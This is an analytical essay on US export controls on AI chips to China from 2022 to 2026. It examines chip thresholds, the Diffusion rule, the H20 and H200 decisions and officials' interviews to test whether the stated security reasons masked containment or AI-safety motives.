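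| Verification | Inspection of buyers | Mutual inspection, including US laboratories | None needed | Checks on buyers and chips; no offer to inspect US laboratories |

Some rows are better tests than others. BIS regulates exports, so it could not use these rules to cap an American company's training at home, whatever its concerns. For the same reason, the fact that BIS never offered to open American laboratories is weak evidence. But it could have attached safety conditions to foreign licences or restricted ordinary industrial chips, so its choices on those two points are more informative.

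The controls leave out some ordinary chips, which does not fit an attack on China's whole economy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule left out chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and that stay under a performance limit. The bureau also asked the public how to spare more chips that raise no concern about training large AI systems. In January 2025 the White House wrote that its measures still permitted "general-purpose applications from telecommunications to banking". American companies sell a lot of gaming chips in China, so commerce may explain part of this restraint.

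The restrictions on chipmaking tools fit an economic purpose better, because a factory that can make AI processors can make phone processors too. In 2022, though, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised case-by-case review for factories in China with American or close partner-country owners, and presumed denial for Chinese-owned ones. This policy spares some Chinese jobs and customers but holds back Chinese chipmakers. It also makes military sense, since a Korean-owned plant is less likely to serve the Chinese army.

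In the same rule, BIS foresaw that it might replace its new chip control if other governments adopted a joint one, but it did not describe anything China could do to have the control lifted.

### The H100, the H800 and the H20

Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when the controls began. Nvidia then made the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 rule and the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule, so the differences between the three chips reflect what BIS measured.

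The main measure since 2023 is total processing performance, or TPP. For a chip maker's published speed, the calculation is simple:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Morrison Foerster reported that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, which is also about 15,800 each.

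The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions together: a processing score of at least 4,800, on a slightly different formula, and at least 600 gigabytes a second of data transfer to other chips. In 2023 BIS dropped the transfer condition and created two tiers:

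- Upper tier: TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- Lower tier: TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

An exporter could send some lower-tier chips to China without a licence after notifying BIS.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
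| H100 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | ≈ 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed | Upper tier |
| H800 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | ≈ 19.4 | 400 GB/s | No licence needed | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370 | ≈ 2.9 | 900 GB/s | No licence needed | Below both tiers |

The H100 result fits every purpose, because anyone who wanted to stop weapons, dangerous models or Chinese growth would restrict the fastest chip.

Nvidia's H800 had a slower link between chips than the H100 but an equally fast processor. Chinese companies could buy it for roughly seven months in 2023, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. This gap in the controls doesn't fit any of the purposes well, and it probably reflects a mistake about how much slower links would hinder training. When the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule in 2023, it explained that certain additional chips offered "nearly comparable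 AI model training capability", which shows that it was judging chips by their usefulness for training AI.

The formula supports that reading. Engineers who simulate nuclear explosions usually want 64-bit numbers for accuracy, while AI developers can use 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Nvidia advertised about 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second for the H100, and the formula multiplies 60 by 64 to give a score of 3,840. On that score alone, the H100 would fall in the lower tier, but its speed at AI arithmetic puts it far above the upper limit. AI can also help to design weapons, so a military purpose remains possible, but a threshold built around traditional nuclear simulation would have been different.

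Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the limits. Its TPP is about 30 points below 2,400. To keep its density below 3.2, the silicon had to be larger than about 740 square millimetres, so Nvidia made it as big as the H100's, with about 15 percent of the processing power. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which matters a lot for running a finished model. An army that wants AI to help with planning or intelligence mostly needs to run models, so a control with a military purpose should have covered the H20. Leaving it out is easier to justify if the main worry is the training of frontier models, and hard to explain if the aim was to hold back the Chinese economy, since Nvidia made the chip for Chinese buyers.

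### Country caps and free supply to allies

The January 2025 Diffusion rule was the closest BIS came to limiting total computing power, which an official worried about catastrophic risk might want to do. According to the White House, buyers in most countries could order up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. Beyond that, the rule allowed each country 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. A company from outside the closest allies could buy up to 320,000 over two years if it met security requirements and obtained special status. The 18 closest allies faced no limit.

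These numbers do not match the military concern about small quantities of chips, because under the rule a buyer in Thailand could have bought more than a thousand H100s in a year without a licence. That is a modest quantity for a frontier developer, though, which fits BIS's explanation that it was worried about large clusters.

The small-order allowance gave a buyer too few chips to train a frontier model of the time, but a country's whole cap, collected in one place, was enough. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 does just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a country's cap of 50,000 would take about 23 days to reach that threshold if the chips worked perfectly, or perhaps two months at the efficiency real clusters achieve. The small-order allowance of 1,700 chips would take nearly two years even at perfect efficiency. BIS had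 set some of its limits only a generation behind the frontier, so it was relying on the frontier to move on.

The list of allies fits a safety purpose less well. BIS sorted countries by the strength of their export controls and their alignment with the United States. It asked companies to protect chips and model weights from theft, but not whether they tested their models for dangerous behaviour. A reckless laboratory in Canada could have bought any number of chips, while a careful one in Switzerland or Poland would have faced a cap. Capping Poland, a NATO member, was also a poor way to hold back China if that was the only goal, although BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

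American companies did face one limit. Large cloud providers that wanted the easiest terms could install no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and less than 7 percent in any one country outside it. The White House said this would extend American leadership while "keeping frontier training at home". Leadership of this kind is a fourth purpose, which overlaps with all the others but could be achieved without making China poor or AI safe.

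### The rescission and the H20's return

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it. That removed the quantity limits and the control on model weights, the parts that best suited a concern about catastrophic risk. BIS kept the older restrictions on China. In June 2026 it confirmed that companies based in China needed licences wherever they received the chips, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

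The rescission left Chinese companies a way around the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in neighbouring countries. As WilmerHale pointed out, BIS had long advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. Officials set on containment could have acted sooner, though BIS may have doubted that it had the legal power.

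The H20's history is harder to explain by any single purpose. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia disclosed that officials had cited the risk that the chip would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speeds, which the 2023 formula did not include. This step fits the aim of holding China back at least as well as it fits a military purpose.

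In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. The next month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. The payment did not reduce whatever danger an H20 in a Chinese supercomputer might have posed in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That could serve long-term containment, because a dependent rival is easier to cut off, but in the short term it gave Chinese companies chips they wanted.

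### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's processing speed and much faster memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau named beside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. The new TPP limit is just above that of a chip already on sale, and more than four times the 4,800 limit that had applied to China since 2022.

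BIS's conditions for a licence suit several purposes. Buyers must screen their customers and keep out military users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export to confirm they perform as described. Exporters must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or use factory capacity American customers need. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), eligible chips also faced a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States.

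Screening fits a military purpose, and putting American orders first fits a wish to stay ahead. None of these conditions requires the buyer to make its models safe. BIS could have asked buyers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, or not to publish the weights of dangerous models. These requirements would have been hard to enforce, but a promise to keep out military users is also hard to enforce.

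BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that wanted the chips outside China. The same company could therefore get an H200 more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor, although a chip in Malaysia would be further from the Chinese army. A commercial explanation is more plausible than a security one, because Nvidia competes with Huawei in China, while elsewhere American cloud companies can hope to win the customer.

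Drawing on documents released by a House committee, Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* put total approvals at nearly 880,000 chips. That is more than 17 times what the Diffusion rule would have allowed a country like Poland without an agreement or special status, though the documents did not specify which chips each company had applied for. Officials refused some requests. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000.

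The approvals fit poorly with the military explanation. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that officials had cleared 150,000 chips for Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to the list in June 2026, after they received their approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

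Few of the chips reached buyers quickly. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was now the bigger obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent needed Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of these and related chips in a single quarter.

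A government trying to deprive China's economy of computing power would not have approved the H200 sales. China restricted the imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors, so some of its shortage in 2026 was its own choice. The approvals are good evidence against containment as the aim of the H200 policy, but weaker evidence about the stricter earlier rules, which BIS wrote under a different president.

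### Renting chips after November 2026

The November 2026 rule closed much of the rental route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s or H200s. At perfect efficiency, 750 H100s would need more than four years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer needs. A limit this low fits a concern about small military uses, or a wish to deny Chinese companies nearly all rented computing power.

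Amodei had worried less, on safety grounds, about renting chips to Chinese companies than about selling to them. BIS, however, was stricter on renting. Its sales policy had let Tencent seek 150,000 chips at home, while its rental rule required a licence for more than a few hundred abroad. The difference makes more sense if the aim was to keep China away from the newest chips, because renters could use the latest chips in Malaysian data centres, while those approved for sale were older.

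The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products for shoppers and videos for social media users. Chinese online retailers can therefore go on renting American chips for one of the most profitable uses of AI. Officials who wanted to damage China's economy would have had little reason to allow this, so the exemption fits better with a concern about weapons or frontier models. But it also protects the income of the data centres and of Nvidia, so it doesn't prove that the motive was purely security.

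Other parts of the rule suggest that it was not motivated by a general concern about catastrophic risk. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on the weights of advanced closed models among the provisions BIS removed when it formally rescinded the Diffusion rule. BIS had never enforced that control, but it was the measure most clearly aimed at misuse by anyone, anywhere.

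BIS also required licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It exempted qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. The rule again sorts companies by nationality, which may be a reasonable way to predict who will pass chips to China but is a poor way to judge whether a company will build a safe model.

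By the end of November 2026, BIS would still presume denial of license applications to export the newest chips to China. It would review applications for the H200 case by case, but Nvidia was not shipping the chip and Beijing was blocking large imports of it. China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures against the rental rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

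### Military-civil fusion and overlapping purposes

Defenders of the controls reply that military-civil fusion makes it unworkable to target only the military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a modest version of this argument in 2023, when asked about Americans who help Chinese chip factories. It conceded that some of this work may have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, but saw a "significant possibility" of a connection and invited anyone who disagreed to explain why in a licence application.

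A 2026 case supports the claim that screening is difficult. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* summarized a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that had passed the American review. Reporters found no sign of activity at its address, and corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front.

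The government's approval of the sales is a problem for this reply. If military-civil fusion makes every Chinese buyer a likely supplier to the army, BIS should not have cleared hundreds of thousands of chips as fast as the H100. If screening and conditions are good enough for those chips, they might have been good enough for some hospitals and universities in 2022. A defender can answer that the H200 was two generations old by late 2026 and so gave China less of an advantage. But that answer concerns China's position relative to the United States, and the chip is still as useful for simulating missiles as it was when new.

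Another reply is that one design can serve several purposes, so looking for a single one is a mistake. Officials often defend the controls this way. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the November rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands", strengthen national security laws and help protect America's lead in AI. A ban on the H100 serves each purpose in the table, and officials with different fears could have agreed on it.

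That reply is valid, but it defends the safety explanation less well than the military one. The controls lack features that only a safety purpose would call for, such as conditions on how buyers test their models, and BIS has removed its control on model weights. Some people in government may still have cared about catastrophic risk, since having fewer chips in China might reduce that risk as a side effect.

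The charge of containment is more plausible in a narrower form than Chinese ministries usually give it. The exclusions for gaming chips and shopping recommendations are compatible with a plan to keep Chinese companies behind in frontier AI, whatever its motive, but they don't fit a plan to hold back the whole economy. The thresholds based on training speed, the restrictions on Chinese-owned companies abroad and the limit on rented chips fit the narrower plan well. The H200 approvals fit it less easily, though exporters must sell China no more than half as many of these chips as they sell at home, a limit meant to preserve an American lead.

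## Whether concern about advanced AI lay behind the official text

The design of the controls shows what they were likely to achieve, but not what worried the people who planned them. Three officials behind the 2022 rule have since explained their reasons in interviews. They expected AI to become far more powerful, which BIS hardly mentioned in the rule. The interviews point much more to a fear that China would have such systems first than to a fear that nobody would be able to control them.

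### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser throughout President Biden's term, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he created a White House directorate for technology and national security and felt responsible for keeping on top of the chip controls himself. On September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its first rule, he spoke at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group. Four days earlier, according to SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), the group had warned that the United States could lose a fierce technology competition with China.

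Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the US had long used a "sliding scale" for export controls, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. This let a rival buy better chips as American chips improved, so the gap stayed about the same. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS then set fixed limits, which it tightened in 2023. Fixed limits hold a rival at one level while American chips improve, so the gap grows.

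Sullivan said he wanted a lead because computing was helping scientists make discoveries, creating economic growth and driving military modernization. He also said the US had to stop competitors from using American technology against it or against their own people. He pointed to the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be used "to impose costs on adversaries". He mentioned AI as one item in a list of computing technologies, and did not mention accidents, misaligned systems or loss of control.

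The speech is good evidence for part of the Chinese charge. Sullivan spoke of a competitor determined to overtake American technological leadership, and he mixed economic reasons with military ones more freely than BIS did. The speech is weaker evidence of a plan to hold back China's whole economy, because he called for the largest possible lead only in certain foundational technologies.

Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, explained the speech's legal importance to ChinaTalk a few days after the rule came out (Schneider and Zhang 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*). He recalled that after the Cold War, governments mostly controlled goods with an identifiable link to weapons. In 2018 Congress told officials, through ECRA, to look for important technologies outside that group, but it didn't define what national security meant there. Wolf thought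 nobody in government had clearly defined it until Sullivan did. He described the rule as BIS carrying out the national security adviser's instructions, and saw nothing in it that indicated a purely economic motive.

Wolf represented many of the companies the rule affected, so his favourable reading carries some weight, though a lawyer who deals with BIS also has reason to be polite about it. He was judging the text of the rule, so he couldn't exclude motives that officials had kept out of it.

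A month after the speech, Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. An interviewer in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) suggested that this was quite different from seeking the largest possible lead. Sullivan replied that the US still sold China many chips for games and electronics, and restricted only high-end ones. He added that the small yard was partly meant to "communicate a degree of restraint", so that China would be cautious about retaliating, for instance by withholding rare earths.

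If officials left gaming chips out of the controls partly to avoid retaliation, the exclusion is weaker evidence that Washington did not want to harm China's wider economy.

### What the officials expected from AI

Ben Buchanan held several posts in the Biden White House, including special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview, he traced the policy to two events of 2020. Dario Amodei and other researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published work on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models improve with more compute. OpenAI then released GPT-3, a large language model that seemed to confirm that spending more on compute would produce more capable systems.

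Buchanan said that was enough to convince him and others about to join the administration. In the summer of 2020 he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the US should worry less about data and more about computing power. At the White House he worked on the controls with a small group that included Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They spent 2021 and 2022 getting the policy through the government and finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

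Chhabra, now head of national security policy at Anthropic, played a central role in this work. Brookings (2022), an American think tank, introduced him as the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security a week before the rule appeared. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (September 2025) that the development of language models was "a big focus" when the controls went into place, but that people could most easily understand the chips' use in computers that model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He said this use was real, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

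His remark is the best available evidence that officials publicly played down an important reason for the controls. It also casts doubt on BIS's later claim that the early controls rested on the military value of small quantities of chips. A weapons laboratory that needs few chips can probably get them despite a ban, whereas a company training frontier models needs many thousands.

Buchanan defended the official reasons more strongly, saying that everything in the justification was "completely true" and that the controls made sense even without assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was coming. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can believe that chips help weapons designers and still care more about something else.

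Some of the officials took the possibility of AGI seriously. *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* quotes a New York Times interview in which Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration was "building a foundation for something that was coming" after its time in office. He called this a matter of American national security and economic strength. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan organised an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might unfold. The scenarios included trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

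The exercise is useful evidence because it took place in the year of the first controls, whereas most of the interviews came three years later. But its results remain classified, and The Verge doesn't say whether it took place before or after October. The exercise shows that AGI was on a list of possibilities, but not that expecting AGI led anyone to restrict chips.

Sullivan has described the role of AI in two slightly different ways. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would "transform basically everything" and that compute was central to an advantage in it. Earlier, in August 2025, he had told the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the original impetus was to avoid giving a competitor an input for its national security. He said generative AI then affected how officials thought about that advantage and about which technologies to restrict.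 It is therefore unclear how much frontier models influenced his own decision in 2022, as opposed to his staff's thinking.

### Loss of control or American advantage

On the podcast, Sullivan sorted the issues raised by AI into security, economics, society and existential questions. He called the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" and said he was concentrating on the others. When the host, Nathan Labenz, said he took existential risks more seriously, Sullivan replied that he took them seriously too but felt less equipped to address them. He thought dealing well with nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, would prepare governments for the larger ones.

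Labenz also gave Sullivan a chance to cite loss of control as a reason for restricting compute. Labenz worried that someone might use a huge data centre in Saudi Arabia to start a process in which AI rapidly improves itself, beyond American control. Sullivan strongly agreed with him that the most advanced training should happen in the US, but did not say he shared this fear. He had already given a different reason, which was that the US had once depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for compute.

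Sullivan said of the race to develop AGI, "I would like to see the United States win that race", and added that denying China high-end compute would help. He said being ahead could provide military and intelligence capabilities and tools of economic statecraft, including coercive ones. Coercive economic tools go beyond the military purposes that BIS cited. A Chinese official could fairly quote this passage as evidence that Washington wanted to be able to put economic pressure on other countries as well as to defend itself.

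Sullivan was answering a series of questions that began with Labenz asking whether the argument for the controls had drifted. Labenz had heard supporters move from denying China military applications, to denying it frontier models, to making sure that the US could run ten times as many AI agents. He said that an ordinary person in China might see this as an attempt to take away their AI doctor. Sullivan answered that the US was "absolutely not" trying to do that, and that he did not expect the controls to have that effect. He said he didn't know where the tenfold advantage in agents fitted, and returned to the importance of being first.

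Buchanan said that a lead in compute buys the US time, a phrase AI safety advocates also use. If the US doesn't use that time, he said, "we get zero points". Amodei would use it to make AI safe, whereas Buchanan wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI. He illustrated the danger of failing to do so with the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany put to better use in the Second.

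Chhabra was less forthcoming. When Jordan Schneider asked him in the September 2025 interview how far the more science-fiction possibilities had influenced policymaking, he didn't answer and talked instead about present-day cyber risks, estimating that someone could use AI to repeat a famous data breach for less than fifty cents. He may have avoided the question because the answer was awkward, or because he found cyberattacks easier to discuss.

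All these accounts share the problem of hindsight. By 2025 nearly everyone in Washington thought AI was important, and having thought so in 2021 reflected well on a former official. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls, and Buchanan disclosed that he does some advising for it. Their claim to have foreseen the importance of compute is still believable, since Buchanan had published the argument before he had a policy to defend. Their ties to Anthropic also make their silence about loss of control more significant, because a former official who had restricted chips to prevent an AI catastrophe could expect a sympathetic hearing at a company known for its safety research.

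### How safety researchers influenced the policy

Although these officials did not give the safety advocates' reasons, they drew on some of the same research and had worked in some of the same places. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a network of people and money behind the controls. Citing *Wired*, it names Chhabra, Buchanan and Jason Matheny among several people who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, the think tank RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

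Transformer concludes that the Biden administration's strategy was driven partly by concern about AGI and by the belief that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Its evidence is stronger for the years after ChatGPT, when the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" spread among policymakers, than for 2021 and 2022. It also wrongly says that the first rule, issued in October 2022, covered model weights, which BIS did not control until January 2025.

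The publication discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from describing that foundation's influence. However, the article draws on a paper by its author and colleagues that criticises the idea of an AI race, and it reads as a case against that idea. Its account of who worked where and who paid whom is probably reliable, but a foundation's funding of a think tank does not show that officials adopted the foundation's reasons.

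The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives more attention to ideas. It traces the controls to compute governance, which AI alignment researchers helped to popularise, and to Washington's enthusiasm for "choke points", the technologies that a rival cannot easily get elsewhere. According to the essay, early compute governance aimed to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China, which might misuse AI and might also gain a strategic advantage by reaching AGI first.

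The essay claims that former CSET staff in the government heavily influenced Sullivan, but it gives no source. Buchanan's interview partly supports the claim. He said that Sullivan gave the small group "a lot of rope", and that Sullivan and other senior White House staff heard them out when the world was focused on the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The essay opposes the controls throughout and sometimes overstates its case. For example, it says that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection with the military, but the Pentagon lists Tencent as a company linked to the Chinese military.

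Both publications describe ideas that lost their original purpose when officials in Washington adopted them. The Cairo Review notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about decisive strategic advantage well before ChatGPT, when he was comparing open and closed AI development, not discussing rivalry between great powers. Officials took from this body of work the belief that AI could be extremely powerful and that compute was the way to influence it. They seem to have paid much less attention to the worry that developers might be unable to control it.

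One reason may be that safety researchers seldom talked to officials about the danger of losing control of AI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Mark Beall told a group of AI researchers that many people, including some in the room, had until recently thought it dangerous to discuss AGI in Washington. They feared that telling officials about it would speed up the risks that concerned them. Beall gave no dates, but if he meant the years before 2022, few people would have been discussing loss of control with the officials planning the first rule.

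The change from Biden to Trump offers a rough test of how much beliefs about AI mattered. According to Transformer, several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's leading official on AI, wanted the world to run on American technology. A government that doesn't expect AGI soon has less reason to deny a rival chips, and Trump's administration approved the H200 for China. But Trump differed from Biden in other ways. Sullivan thinks Trump sees China mainly in economic terms, and The Verge credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading him to allow the sales. The reversal is consistent with the view that fear of losing a race to AGI had supported the earlier policy, but doesn't prove it.

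### Explaining the difference without a pretext

A reason is a pretext if it did not motivate the people who gave it. Chhabra came close to admitting this about one of BIS's reasons in the remark about nuclear modelling. To show that the whole military case was a pretext, a critic would need something like a memo in which officials decided to slow China's economy and then looked for a military justification. No such memo is public. Without one, the critic has to infer pretext from the mismatch between BIS's reasons and those of safety advocates, but that mismatch has several other possible explanations.

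The simplest explanation for why advocates talk about catastrophe and BIS does not is that advocates and officials are different people who want the controls for different reasons. If so, officials should give security reasons even when they are free to speak, and they do. Chhabra no longer has to fit his words to ECRA, yet he still justifies the controls by pointing to the Chinese military's access to commercial technology. The two groups do overlap, since Matheny came from research on existential risk and Chhabra went to Anthropic. Anthropic also had a contract with the Defense Department when Chhabra gave his interview, so he still had reason to use the language of national security. Even so, this explanation has better support than pretext.

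The law could also explain why BIS left some reasons out. ECRA has no clear category for AI that escapes human control, so a lawyer might have struck such a passage from a draft. Drafts or legal advice would show whether this happened, but none has become public, and no official in these interviews says they wanted to cite loss of control but could not. The law is a poor explanation for BIS's near silence about language models in 2022, because a year later, under the same law, BIS wrote openly about restricting chips that train large AI models. Chhabra's explanation, that people in 2022 found nuclear weapons easier to understand, is more convincing.

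Officials may also have backed the same policy for different reasons. Wolf told Schneider and Zhang that BIS publishes nothing until the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments have reviewed and cleared it. Officials at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, could have cared about warhead simulation whatever the White House thought about language models. Buchanan remembered a long negotiation. He said he was "always maximalist" and would have restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner, while Sullivan had to balance other concerns.

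The departments' written comments on the draft rule would show which reasons mattered to whom, but they are not public, so the main evidence for a coalition is Buchanan's and Wolf's descriptions of the process. Those descriptions make it unlikely that one hidden motive explains the whole policy, though a coalition can easily include people who want to contain China.

Independent research supports the view that the military part of the coalition was sincere. Since the 1990s, Washington had screened individual buyers, approving sales to civilian users and refusing those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's army. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) argues that the US began restricting the whole country instead because it could no longer tell peaceful purchases from military ones. In Kot's account, this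 became harder for foreign governments as China's private companies became more subordinate to the state and its civilian industry more entangled with the army.

If Kot is right, officials could have meant what they said and still seriously damaged civilian industry. He quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who said in 2022 that the US was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and an analyst who thought the US was trying to stop China from becoming an advanced economic peer. His theory can explain both statements. But China was also becoming richer and more powerful in the same decades, so a government that wanted to contain it would have tightened controls at about the same time. Kot warns that a single case cannot settle the matter.

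The remaining explanation is that advocates may have used the language of national security because it works in Washington. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Evidence for this explanation would be people who gave safety reasons to one another and security reasons to the government. Amodei fits fairly well. The Cairo Review quotes him warning in 2017 that an AI race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In 2025 he defended the controls to ChinaTalk as a way to gain time for safety, while Anthropic's comment to BIS referred to American dominance. But he may instead have changed his mind about China, which would produce much the same record.

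That evidence covers what advocates wrote after the controls existed. It would bear on the 2022 rule only if someone had persuaded officials in 2021 or 2022 to adopt a safety measure by presenting it as a defence measure. Matheny had the background and position to do this, but neither Transformer nor Buchanan reports that he did. If he or anyone else did, the official security rationale concealed a concern about safety, which is the opposite of what Chinese critics allege.

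## Whether the charge of containment affects cooperation on AI safety

Whatever the officials who wrote the chip controls intended, the belief that they aimed at containment could keep the United States and China from dealing together with dangers that both governments say they fear. Fu Ying and Xiao Qian argue, roughly, that Chinese officials will find it hard to trust Washington's safety proposals while it keeps trying to slow Chinese technology. Western sceptics suspect that Beijing complains of containment to avoid making commitments.

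If the controls are the obstacle, cooperation should stall after new restrictions and pick up when Washington eases them. If the complaint about containment is an excuse, Beijing should keep avoiding commitments even after Washington eases the controls.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, a month after BIS tightened its chip rules, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the planners of the 2022 controls, led the American team together with a State Department official. The head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team.

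American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation raised them anyway. In their accounts of the meeting, Beijing protested American restrictions on Chinese AI and Washington mentioned China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

A week before this disappointing result, the Commerce Department withdrew licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. But that was not the only new US measure against China, since Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars on the day of the talks. Sceptics can point out that Beijing sent an America specialist and used the session to complain. Beijing can answer that Washington had refused in advance to discuss its main concern. Neither government is known to have proposed a specific commitment,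 so there was little for the other to evade.

Six months later, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, on American orders, had just stopped supplying some Chinese customers with advanced AI chips. Xi objected to the chip controls at the meeting, telling Biden that a "small yard" with "high fences" was no way for a major country to behave, but he still agreed to the nuclear statement.

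The Lima statement fits neither claim well. Xi's grievance did not stop him from agreeing that humans should control nuclear decisions, and he didn't use it as an excuse to refuse. But the commitment required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand those decisions to a machine, and the statement gave neither any way to check on the other.

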